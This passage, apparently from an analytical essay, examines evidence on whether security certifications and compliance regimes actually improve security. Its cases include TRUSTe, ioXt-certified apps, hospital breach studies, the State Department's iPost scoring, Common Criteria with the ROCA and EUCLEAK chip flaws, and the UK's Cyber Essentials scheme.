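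TRUSTe's membership also appears to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 websites with TRUSTe seals in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. He suggests that reputable early members such as Microsoft gave the seal a good name, which less reputable companies could then exploit. He had no records of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged them by their later behaviour.

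BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local branch of the Bureau and examined them in more detail. Of its 287 certified sites in the data, 3 (1.0%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the advantage over uncertified ones could be due to chance. The closer examination also slowed the scheme, which had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates. The Bureau later closed it to new applicants.

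### Certified apps for household devices

In *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues checked the code of 11 Android apps for ten common mistakes in the use of encryption. The apps control household devices such as cameras and thermostats, and all were certified by ioXt, an industry alliance that also runs the standard. The researchers found 35 flaws across nine of the certified apps, and 22 flaws across eight of 11 comparable uncertified apps.

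The certified apps averaged about three flaws each and the others two, but 11 apps in each group are too few to show that certified apps are worse. The researchers conclude that the two groups were similarly vulnerable. Some of the flaws were serious. One app accepted any digital certificate at login, so an attacker on the same network could have impersonated the company's server and stolen users' passwords.

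Another app, from the development platform Tuya, contained code that seemed designed to deceive a reviewer. Code that encrypts data has to name a method, and ECB is a weak one because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically, leaving patterns visible. The app's code started with the name of a stronger method, GCM, and shifted two of its letters along the alphabet to produce "ECB". Anyone skimming the code would have seen only the stronger method, and a search for "ECB" would have found nothing. The researchers could not prove what the programmer intended, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to write it that way.

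Assessors who relied on automated tools would have missed much of this. The researchers ran three such tools. Together, the tools raised 772 alarms but found only 22 of the 35 flaws, and none detected the disguised code. A laboratory would have needed someone to read the code suspiciously. The licensing system doesn't reward that effort, because regulators license laboratories for following proper procedures, not for finding flaws.

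Mandal and colleagues could not establish that any of the apps violated ioXt's standard, because phrases such as "where possible" left a lot to the developer's discretion. The flaws therefore do not prove that ioXt's assessors broke their own rules. As in Edelman's study, the problem lies partly in vague or missing requirements and partly with the assessor. Most of the 173 users the researchers surveyed nevertheless trusted certified apps to be secure, and still did after reading about ways certification could fail.

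### Giving assessors a reason to look

The PCI council tests scanning companies on websites with planted faults before it approves them. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it changes these tests constantly so that companies can't tune their scanners to pass. But a company knows when it is taking an approval test. Ordering scans under an ordinary customer's name, as the researchers did, would show how the company treats paying clients. The same method could work for other kinds of assessor, including those who evaluate AI models.

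The council also warns companies or removes them from its list after feedback from their customers. Customers are likely to complain about a scanner that fails them unfairly, as Scanner 2 did when it reported an imaginary fault. They have much less reason to complain about one that lets them pass, so this feedback could easily push scanners towards leniency.

Another possibility is Edelman's proposal to make certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe's terms prohibited the public from relying on its certificates, so it had little to lose if it approved a dishonest site. Liability would give certifiers a reason to check more thoroughly, though they would probably raise their fees and might refuse applicants who were hard to assess.

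In an older arrangement, the assessor is someone who already bears the losses. Anderson and Fuloria describe how insurers helped devise certification for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, after a series of explosions. Underwriters' Laboratories, founded in 1894, began by testing products such as fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. Unlike a scanning company, which collects its fee even when it approves a bad website, an insurer might have to pay for the building if it approved a bad fire door.

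## Whether organisations change their systems or only their paperwork

The fourth premise is that organisations change their systems to comply. Even a careful assessment prevents nothing unless the organisation fixes what the assessor finds. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, compare symbolic adoption to putting a burglar-alarm sticker on a house that has no alarm. The organisation gains approval for having a practice but keeps it apart from its daily work. In substantive adoption, the practice becomes part of how people do their jobs.

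Most organisations probably fall somewhere between changing their systems and changing only their paperwork. One hospital might encrypt every laptop, another might buy encryption software and never install it, and a third might install it without teaching anyone to use it. All three could truthfully tell an auditor that they own the software.

### Why box-ticking can be a sensible choice

An auditor can read a policy in an hour, but checking whether thousands of computers follow it might take weeks. Organisations therefore have good reason to work on the policy first. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that organisations spend a lot of time preparing for an audit and then tend to neglect its findings until the next one approaches.

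Staff time is another reason organisations change only their paperwork. An organisation can write a rule about reviewing access logs in one go, but its staff then have to review the logs every week. Angst and colleagues expected organisations with few resources to choose symbolic adoption for this reason, and those under close scrutiny to avoid it. They cite earlier research on American hospitals that had to adopt a quality management programme, which found that hospitals facing active inspections were more likely to adopt it in substance.

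Some laws also reward conformity directly. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against lawsuits over a data breach if it has a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The business must also comply with its own programme, so a document that everyone ignores should not be enough. But Choi, in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, argues that NIST's recent frameworks avoid concrete measurements and tolerate a broad range of practices. If so, a court would have little to judge the programme against. Choi also quotes the legal scholar David Thaw, who observed that regulators judge whether organisations follow certain practices, not whether the practices work, partly because it is hard to prove that a practice prevented a breach.

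A business that wants this protection may do better to spend its next dollar on records of its conformity than on a repair that would prevent more breaches. The law could still do some good by persuading businesses with no security programme to start one. Lawmakers can also base protection on the condition of the data instead of on a document. Some states, for example, exempt encrypted data from their breach notification laws.

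### What would distinguish real change

An organisation can write a new policy whether or not it changes its systems, so the policy is weak evidence either way. Repeated measurements of the systems are much better evidence. Suppose a researcher checks every week what share of a company's computers have the latest security updates. If the share jumps from 60% to 95% just before an audit and is back at 60% two months later, the company was preparing for the audit. If it stays at 95%, the company has changed how it works. A single inspection, even a hands-on one like the tests in Cyber Essentials Plus, could not distinguish these two cases.

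Researchers outside the company rarely have such data, so they have to look for other signs of change. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) uses firms' hiring of security staff after a breach. Employing staff costs more than writing a policy, so hiring is harder to fake, although a firm could hire people mainly to write policies.

### Breaches at American hospitals

Angst and colleagues studied why hospitals kept having breaches while spending more on security. Their data on US hospitals ran from 2005 to 2013 and grew from 3,998 hospitals to 5,882, about 80% of the country's total. They counted how many of ten security technologies, such as antivirus software and iris scanners, each hospital used, and matched the hospitals to 938 publicly reported breaches.

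The researchers could not observe whether staff used security technologies properly, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. They interpreted the group whose risk rose steeply as symbolic adopters and the group whose risk levelled off after 2006 as substantive adopters. Among the supposed symbolic adopters, risk rose faster at hospitals with more security technologies.

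This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The model formed the groups from the breach records, so one group would be expected to have a worse record. The independent evidence for the labels comes from seven predictions about which hospitals would be symbolic adopters, six of which were correct. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit and religious, to belong to smaller hospital systems, and to be slower to adopt new technology. The researchers also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but they were less likely to be. An old, small hospital might also have more breaches because it has outdated computers and no money to replace them, even if its staff take security seriously.

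The researchers' method of counting breaches is another difficulty. When a hospital system's parent organisation had a breach, they recorded a breach at every hospital in the system, because most hospitals shared patient databases within their system. They found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, who had searched the same sources for the same years, found 234.

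The group of symbolic adopters must also have been small. By the model's estimate, their yearly risk of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If both figures are accurate, at most about one hospital in eighteen was a symbolic adopter (0.021 / 0.38 ≈ 0.055). For-profit hospitals had about 83 times the odds of being in the group, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 1,000. Because the group was so small and so heavily for-profit, it might partly reflect breaches at a few companies that each owned several hospitals.

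Among substantive adopters, hospitals with more technologies started with a higher risk of a breach, and the technologies did not reduce that risk later. The researchers see the benefit of substantive adoption as avoiding the rise in risk that symbolic adopters had. But the estimated yearly effect of each extra technology, measured in log odds, was 0.06 for symbolic adopters and 0.02 for substantive ones, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.01. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The study makes symbolic adoption a plausible explanation for some breaches, but it does not establish how common such adoption was or how much harm it did.

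### A statement that hospitals had to sign

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied the US government's offer of money to hospitals that adopted electronic health records and attested to "meaningful use" of them. SOAPware's *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide for users of its medical records software, reproduces the security requirement for individual clinicians, who had to answer "yes" to having carried out or reviewed a risk analysis and corrected the deficiencies it identified. A requirement of this kind is very easy to satisfy on paper.

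Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar hospitals that did not, then compared how breaches changed in each group. Suppose breaches fall from 5 to 3 per hundred hospitals among those that attest, and from 5 to 4 among the rest. They would attribute one of the two avoided breaches to attestation and the other to changes affecting hospitals in general. Comparing changes also removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time, which a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms cannot do.

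Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their staff increased at first and later declined. Attestation had no apparent link to deliberate breaches by insiders.

The mixed pattern makes these results more believable, because if attesting hospitals were simply more careful, they might have had fewer breaches of every kind from the start. Accidents could have risen early on because staff were learning to use new record systems, or because hospitals had begun to notice mistakes they used to miss. However, a hospital that appointed a better security manager might both attest and repair its systems that year, and matching could not separate the effects of the two on breaches. Attestation also came with new record systems and federal money, so attestation alone might achieve less. This is still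 some of the better evidence that a framework can change systems, and hospitals could have treated the attestation as a formality.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, was less encouraging. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on breaches. The study measured compliance by how compliant hospitals believed they were. Hospitals that already manage security well may also have little left to gain from a list of basic measures.

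### Accreditation on paper and daily scores

Agencies can implement FISMA, the federal security law, in very different ways. Under the traditional method, an agency assessed a system's controls, documented the results, and asked a senior official to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system. Streufert (2010), then the State Department's chief information security officer, told Congress in *Federal Information Security* that this gave only a "snapshot in time". His department had begun to supplement the paperwork with automatic scans.

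The department's software, iPost, collected data on the Windows computers on its main unclassified network and scored each one by adding up points for its weaknesses. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2011), a missing critical update added 10 points, a missing medium-risk update 6, and a missing standard program 5. Each embassy or office received the average score of its computers, and senior managers received monthly letter grades from A+ to F. Local staff could look up which repair would help most and check the next scan to see whether it had worked.

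Streufert reported that in the year to July 2009 the risk score fell by nearly 90% at overseas sites and by 89% at domestic ones. The department then decided to make the same grades three times harder to earn. Route Fifty (2009), a news site for government officials, reported that the cost of certifying and accrediting systems fell by 62%.

GAO surveyed 40 of the department's officials, and their answers suggest that many of the repairs were real. Thirty-one looked at iPost at least once a week. Of the 20 who had changed how their sites installed updates, 16 said iPost had influenced them. One had begun removing obsolete software from new computers before giving them to staff. These are the officials' own accounts, but they describe specific changes to computers, many of which a later scan could confirm.

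The 90% figure is weaker evidence of safety, because it measures only what iPost scored. iPost ignored routers, firewalls, databases and any computer that did not run Windows. The department also could not show that the points reflected the threats it faced. In the same testimony, Streufert said that security-related tickets had more than doubled since 2008 and that attacks with malicious code had risen by 47%. The department may have attracted more attackers or become better at noticing them, so these figures do not prove that the programme failed. But he gave no count of successful intrusions, which would have been a better test.

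Many scans were also incomplete. GAO checked 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010 and found that only 7% had reached every Windows computer at the site. More than a quarter had reached less than 40% of them. A missed scan could improve a site's grade under the scoring rules. A computer with two of the most serious vulnerabilities scored 20 points for them. If scans kept missing it, iPost eventually deleted the old results and gave the computer 5 points for not reporting, plus 1 for each further week, so its score would take another 15 weeks to return to 20. GAO did not report that anyone exploited this, and computers often missed scans because they were switched off.

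The State Department rejected some of the criticism. Its chief financial officer, James Millette, said securing every area GAO had mentioned was "impossible and impracticable", according to Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). This is a reasonable defence of starting with what the department could measure, but not of incomplete scans of the computers the programme did cover.

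Later inspections found more problems. In January 2014 The Washington Times (2014) reported that the department's inspector general had found "significant and recurring weaknesses", some of which earlier reviews had flagged as early as 2011. Federal Times' *Poor org structure led to weak info security at State* (2015) reports that an outside audit the following year found critical deficiencies in risk management and continuous monitoring, the programme's supposed strength. Nextgov's *IG report highlights IT shortfalls at State* (2015) quotes the inspector general as saying that "malicious actors exploited vulnerabilities" at the department. ExecutiveGov reports that security officers audited only 16 of 265 workstations between August 2018 and July 2019, although their job required such checks.

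None of this shows that the department would have been safer with paper accreditation alone. The inspector general's findings concern the whole security programme, much of which iPost never measured, and the department's worldwide diplomatic work attracts unusually capable attackers. The comparison does suggest that frequent measurement leads staff to repair what it measures. It gives them little reason to repair anything else, and it can deteriorate like any other control if nobody checks that the scans are running.

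### Organisations that go beyond the list

Some security professionals say their organisations do more than standards require, which suggests that those organisations care about more than passing. For *Above and Beyond*, Stevens and colleagues surveyed 40 American security professionals online, mostly from government, technology and education. Thirty-seven said their organisations had added measures that they believed the standards did not require. The two most common were multi-factor authentication (32) and software that detects suspicious activity on individual computers (26). Only 10 thought that compliance alone protected their organisation from most threats.

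These answers are evidence against the most cynical version of the claim that organisations only tick boxes, but people who volunteer for a survey about exceeding standards are probably more interested in security than most. The researchers could not verify every answer, and some of the measures may actually have been part of a standard.

An organisation can also do more than a standard requires and still treat the standard as paperwork. One participant called compliance so abstract that it was only a back-covering exercise to make leaders invest in security. Another said organisations often implement even the baseline controls badly. If security teams do their serious work outside the framework, the framework may deserve little credit for that work, except where it helped them get funding.

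The participants' reasons for adding measures support this interpretation. A past security incident was among the reasons in 21 of the 40 responses. Some participants described incidents as useful because a breach made it easier to get money from managers. Three said that adding measures after an incident helped show the organisation that the security team was devoting resources to the problem, and such measures did not always address what had gone wrong. Organisations can therefore adopt measures symbolically even without a standard.

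### The federal software attestation

In January 2026 the US government withdrew a requirement for software companies to attest to their security practices, partly because it considered the requirement box-ticking. Companies that sold software to federal agencies had to sign a statement that they followed certain practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, but did not have to supply a document describing how. The requirement began with a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in September 2022, and the White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

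In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not address insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own policies for checking both. They may continue to use the form and may require vendors to provide a list of a product's software components on request.

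Steven Lipner, who was critical of the Orange Book, defended the attestation in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. He wrote that SAFECode, the software industry group where he is executive director, had not found the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. One signature was valid for the whole government, and agencies did not need scarce software experts to write their own requirements. If each agency now writes its own, vendors will spend time on separate paperwork that they could have spent on their products. The law firm Morrison Foerster also expected more uncertainty for vendors, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

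Lipner argues convincingly that the form was not a burden, but his argument weakens the case that it improved security. He says any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly have met the requirements already. Signing changed nothing for those companies. Any benefit had to come from less mature vendors that improved their practices before signing, but a vendor that had not improved could also sign the form without showing any evidence.

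Vought was right that the requirement was unproven, in the sense that neither he nor its defenders gave figures on flaws or breaches. But requirements tailored by each agency are also unproven, and his memorandum contains no evidence that they work better. Under the new policy, some agencies may keep the form while others drop it, but comparing them would not be a reliable test, because vendors often sell the same product to many agencies. Any improvement that one agency's form brought about would also reach the agencies that had stopped asking for it.

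## Whether certified products and organisations fail less often

People who knew Common Criteria well disagreed about whether it improved security. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) reports that Smith, a former evaluation engineer, believed such schemes do produce more secure products and that vendors hesitate for business reasons. Two months earlier, Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reported that vendors and security experts agreed the scheme had not made software on government systems more secure.

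An industry of independent flaw-finders emerged in the late 1990s. Lipner wrote that their work made it evident that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He cited a talk at a 2008 Common Criteria conference but gave no figures.

In 2004 the scheme's US director, Jean Schaffer, said that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products and added or extended security features in about 40%, as the security blog Shostack + Friends reported at the time. Every product had passed, which could mean that vendors fixed what the laboratories found or that the laboratories were lenient. Her figures are evidence that evaluation changed products, but they don't show whether the improved products resisted attacks better than unevaluated ones.

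### Matching certificates to known flaws

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, compared the scheme's public records with the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of reported software and hardware flaws. They collected 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. Each database entry lists the affected products in a standard format, but a certificate has only a free-text title, so the researchers wrote software to match the two:

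1. It extracts the vendor's name and the version number from the certificate's records.
2. It selects database records with the same vendor and a matching version. It ignores product names shorter than four characters, which would match too easily.
3. It scores how similar the certificate's title is to each record by counting the characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other, with allowance for word order.
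4. If the score is high enough, it assumes that every flaw listed for that record affects the certified product.

Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct. This figure is the method's precision, so it doesn't reflect matches the software missed.

The software linked 88 active certificates (5.4%) and 274 archived ones (7.4%) to at least one known flaw. These percentages may be too low, because the software could link flaws only to the 684 certificates (13% of the total) for which it found a matching product record. It linked about half of those to a flaw, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, because a product is more likely to have a record if somebody has reported a flaw in it.

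The matches also include flaws that no evaluator had to look for, because the software treats the whole product as certified even if the vendor left the faulty feature out of the evaluation. Also, 41% of the flaws were public before the certification date, and the vendor might already have repaired them in the certified version. For their main analysis, the researchers therefore counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid.

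### Whether higher levels mean fewer flaws

If thorough evaluation works, products at higher assurance levels should have fewer flaws, or less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of products on two measures. It runs from −1, when the orders are exactly opposite, through 0, when they are unrelated, to +1, when they are the same. Without ties, the formula is:

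ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of products and d is the difference between a product's two ranks. In this invented example, five products have flaws with average severities on the usual scale from 0 to 10:

| Assurance level | Average severity | Severity rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4 | 1 |

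The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Products at higher levels tend to have milder flaws, but the one at the top level has the second most severe flaws of the five.

The real correlation between assurance level and severity was about this strong. The researchers also tested nine separate assurance requirements, such as how much of the product the vendor had to test:

| | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
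|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Quality of configuration management | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14 (not significant) |
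| Security requirements | −0.07 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Flaw remediation | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Six requirements, including both of those for configuration management (keeping track of every version of every part of a product), had a moderate link with the severity of flaws. Links with the number of flaws were too weak to have much practical meaning, even where they were statistically significant. Most certificates had no recorded flaws, so there were few differences to rank.

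The last row illustrates the detection problem. Flaw remediation requires a vendor to have procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting them. Janovsky and colleagues state that they found no positive associations, but they tested only for negative ones. Judging by their figures, a test for positive associations would have found a significant one between flaw remediation and the number of flaws. A vendor that invites reports probably publishes more flaws, which would make a good practice look slightly harmful.

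Detection could also explain part of the result for severity. If researchers examine highly certified products more closely, they may find more minor flaws, which would lower the average severity even if the worst flaws were just as bad. A high proportion of hardware at the upper certification levels would also lower the average, because flaws that require an attacker to hold the device get lower severity scores. Severity can be averaged only over products with recorded flaws, and the reported significance suggests that the figure of −0.28 comes from about 190 products.

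The association with severity is therefore real in this data, but thorough evaluation is only one of several possible causes. The analysis also can't show whether certified products are safer on average than uncertified ones, because every product in it had a certificate.

Janovsky and colleagues sorted the flaws by cause, which was the closest they came to comparing certified products with others. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, were the most common. The eight leading causes in an earlier study of open-source software were all among the top 15 for certified products. Certified products thus seem to have many of the same kinds of flaws as open-source software, but this doesn't show whether they fail less often.

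### What happens after a flaw appears

Certification might reduce harm if it led vendors to repair flaws faster. Under Common Criteria, a vendor can make minor changes to a certified product through a maintenance update, without a new evaluation. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier checked databases certified at EAL4 with additions. They found known flaws in 25% of those under a maintenance agreement and 85% of those without one. Product age may explain some of this difference, since vendors may enrol mainly their current products, and older ones have had more time to accumulate flaws. The researchers did not claim that the flaws were in the exact configurations the laboratories had evaluated.

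Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products with flaws that had come to light after certification. In one, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to keep it switched off. Another vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation but gave their reasons only in a confidential report. The researchers picked out the most troubling cases rather than a random sample, but the cases show that a product can keep its certificate for years while a published flaw remains in it.

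### ROCA

Janovsky and colleagues excluded smartcards from most of their analysis because the smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. They found only two distinct smartcard flaws in the database, affecting 23 certificates. Smartcards and similar chips go through some of the most demanding evaluations, so the correlations leave out the products that should provide the best case for certification. The evidence about these chips comes from individual flaws instead.

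One of the two was ROCA, which Nemec, Sys and colleagues found in chips made by the German company Infineon (*ROCA*, 2017). The chips generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and the method is secure because nobody can work out the primes from it in a reasonable time. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which greatly reduced the number of possibilities an attacker had to try. The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the chip. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 in computing time, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000.

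The flaw had been in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria EAL5+ since at least 2012. The researchers found it in January 2017 by looking for statistical patterns in many keys, without taking a chip apart or reading its code. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher. The scope of the certificates doesn't fully explain why evaluators missed the flaw, because certificates for some of the affected chips named the faulty software library and its version.

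The certificates did not make it easy to find the affected products either. Estonia used vulnerable chips in its national identity cards, which citizens could also use to vote online. In June 2017, an Austrian provider warned EU governments, naming two certified products and the company that had assembled them, but not the chip's maker. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections. Even if its officials had followed every cross-reference from the certificates in the warning, they would not have reached their own card, which used a different chip with the same library.

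### EUCLEAK

Infineon chips also contained a flaw that evaluators missed for much longer. In *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab describes how to copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to prove their identity when they log in to websites. The device signs a message from the website, using a new secret number k for each signature. The calculation is:

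s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

The private key is d. The values r and s make up the signature, h is a number computed from the message, and N is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to find the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The time Infineon's software took to compute k⁻¹ varied slightly with k. Roche placed a probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signals, and worked out k from the timing. An attacker would need the device for a few minutes, about €10,000 of equipment, and up to a day of computing afterwards. For many accounts the attacker would also need the owner's password. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports a severity score of 4.9 out of 10, and NinjaLab advised that using an affected device was still safer than using none.

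According to Roche, the vulnerable software had existed for over 14 years and had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability assessment. If each evaluation had had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been about one in 4,600 (0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002). Either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the flaw, or the evaluations were far from independent, perhaps because laboratories relied on earlier work on the same software. In both cases, repeated certification gave buyers little additional assurance.

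ROCA and EUCLEAK are convincing evidence that serious faults can survive the strictest evaluations, but much weaker evidence about how certified chips compare with uncertified ones. Researchers choose to attack chips that protect passports, bank cards and computers, and these usually have certificates. Roche needed two years to complete the EUCLEAK attack, and he might have broken an uncertified chip in a week. To show that certified chips are harder to break, the certificate's defenders would need a test in which people with the same skills and budget attacked a sample of both kinds.

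### Cyber Essentials and its five controls

For organisations, Cyber Essentials has the most direct outcome evidence. The UK government launched the scheme in 2014 to protect organisations of any size against common attacks from the internet. It requires five kinds of control:

- firewalls that expose only necessary services to the internet
- secure settings on computers and network devices
- user accounts that give people access only to what they need
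- protection against malware and untrusted software
- prompt installation of security updates

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and a certification body reviews the answers. Certificates last a year. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 31,294 certified organisations in the year to February 2024.

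The scheme is deliberately aimed at a narrow range of attackers, whom the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares to a thief trying a front door to see whether it is locked. The NCSC advises organisations that face more advanced, targeted attacks to take further measures. A foreign intelligence service's successful attack on a certified firm is therefore not evidence against the scheme.

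According to DSIT, Such and colleagues at Lancaster University tested the five controls in 2015 against 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls mitigated 99% of the flaws, and none were mitigated without them. In 2019 the researchers examined 20 small and medium-sized firms and found 137 flaws that applied to at least one of them. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these flaws and partially mitigated another 29%.

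Selection is much less of a problem here because the researchers compared the same flaws with and without the controls. This is good evidence that the list covers the right flaws for its purpose. But the researchers tested working controls, and a certified firm may have installed them badly. Attackers also don't need a software flaw to trick an employee into paying a false invoice. And few firms start with no defences. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses said they already followed all five controls, far more than had the certificate.

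### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, told an audience at the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials that the government could now prove the scheme worked. Her main evidence, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, was that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The NCSC attributes the figure to the company that provides the free insurance included with certification, and on another page presents it under the words "More resilient". *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024), from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, describes the figure as 92% fewer claims by organisations with the controls in place.

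None of these statements gives the number of claims or policies. Suppose each group had 10,000 policies and the uncertified group claimed at 0.12%, the rate the insurer At-Bay reported for its customers. The uncertified group would make 12 claims, and a single claim from the certified group would produce the 92% figure. Two more claims from the certified group would reduce it to 75%. A year earlier, the government gave a figure of 80%, based on claims in 2022. The claim rate of certified organisations therefore fell from 20% to 8% of the comparison group's rate. Chance variation in a small number of claims could easily cause a change this large, but so could improvements in the scheme.

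The comparison group is also unclear. For the earlier figure, DSIT describes it as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The policy is free to certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million, so the uncertified ones presumably bought theirs. Organisations may buy cyber insurance because they expect to need it, and may hardly think about it if they get it free. The free policy covers losses only up to £25,000, and some certified organisations told DSIT's researchers that they already had larger policies. If they claimed on those after a breach, the provider of the free policy would record no claim.

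Selection probably contributes too, but it would have to be very strong to explain the whole 92% figure. In the earlier example, where careful firms had a yearly risk of 2% and careless firms 10%, selection produced a gap of 57%. The gap would be only 80% even if every careful firm had a certificate and no careless firm did. Reaching 92% would require a greater difference between the firms, different habits in making claims, a real benefit from the controls, or some combination of these.

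Claims data suffer less from the detection problem than incident surveys do, and the 92% figure makes some benefit plausible, particularly alongside the Lancaster tests. But it doesn't prove a benefit, and it isn't an estimate of how much getting the certificate would reduce a firm's risk.

### Asking certified organisations

The research company Pye Tait carried out the government's impact evaluation. It surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified, then interviewed 33 of the certificate holders. DSIT explains that successful attacks are hard to count because they are rare and firms may not disclose them, so the evaluation used other measures, most of which are opinions. For example, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats.

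The two groups were not closely comparable. Certification bodies sent the survey to their own customers, and nobody knows how many received it. For the comparison group, the researchers telephoned 8,845 organisations and 6% took part. They adjusted for size and location but did not match individual organisations. They considered surveying firms before and after certification, which would have reduced the selection effect, but compared two groups instead, partly because it was quicker.

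Organisations without the certificate were about as confident in their understanding of cyber security as those with it. The evaluators suggest that the uncertified organisations were overconfident, which may be right. But the evaluators also use the confidence of certified organisations as evidence that the scheme works. Without a measure of actual security, there is no good reason to treat the two groups' confidence differently.

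Certificate holders also rated how far they would have adopted each control without certification, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, these ratings mean the scheme changed very little. The evaluators reply that some respondents may have overestimated what they would have done, but the same respondents' praise for the scheme could be just as unreliable.

The interviews contain better evidence of change. A large business said that Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines that were too old to keep and that nobody would otherwise have been watching. The IT manager of Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, said his firm already met about 90% of the basic requirements, but the hands-on tests for Cyber Essentials Plus revealed problems it could then fix. Replacing an obsolete computer removes a weakness, which greater confidence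 alone does not do, but these accounts do not show how often such changes happen.

### Certified organisations report more attacks

In surveys that cover incidents, uncertified organisations tend to report fewer of them. DSIT cites research by the consultancy Britain Thinks in which 50% of Cyber Essentials users said they had been targeted in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never had the certificate. In the second wave of the UK government's longitudinal survey, organisations that followed at least one security standard were also more likely to report an incident.

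The gap in the Britain Thinks research could appear even if certificates don't attract attackers. If both groups were equally likely to be targeted, certified organisations would only need to be twice as likely to notice an attack. One interviewee described recording more incidents while fewer of them got through. The kinds of firms that get certified may also add to the gap. Government contracts were the main reason 35% of certificate holders first got certified, and firms that handle government data may be more attractive targets. Since both explanations would raise the number of reports, these surveys can't show whether certification increases or reduces successful attacks.

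Clark also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, while 35% had not and 57% found it too difficult to say.

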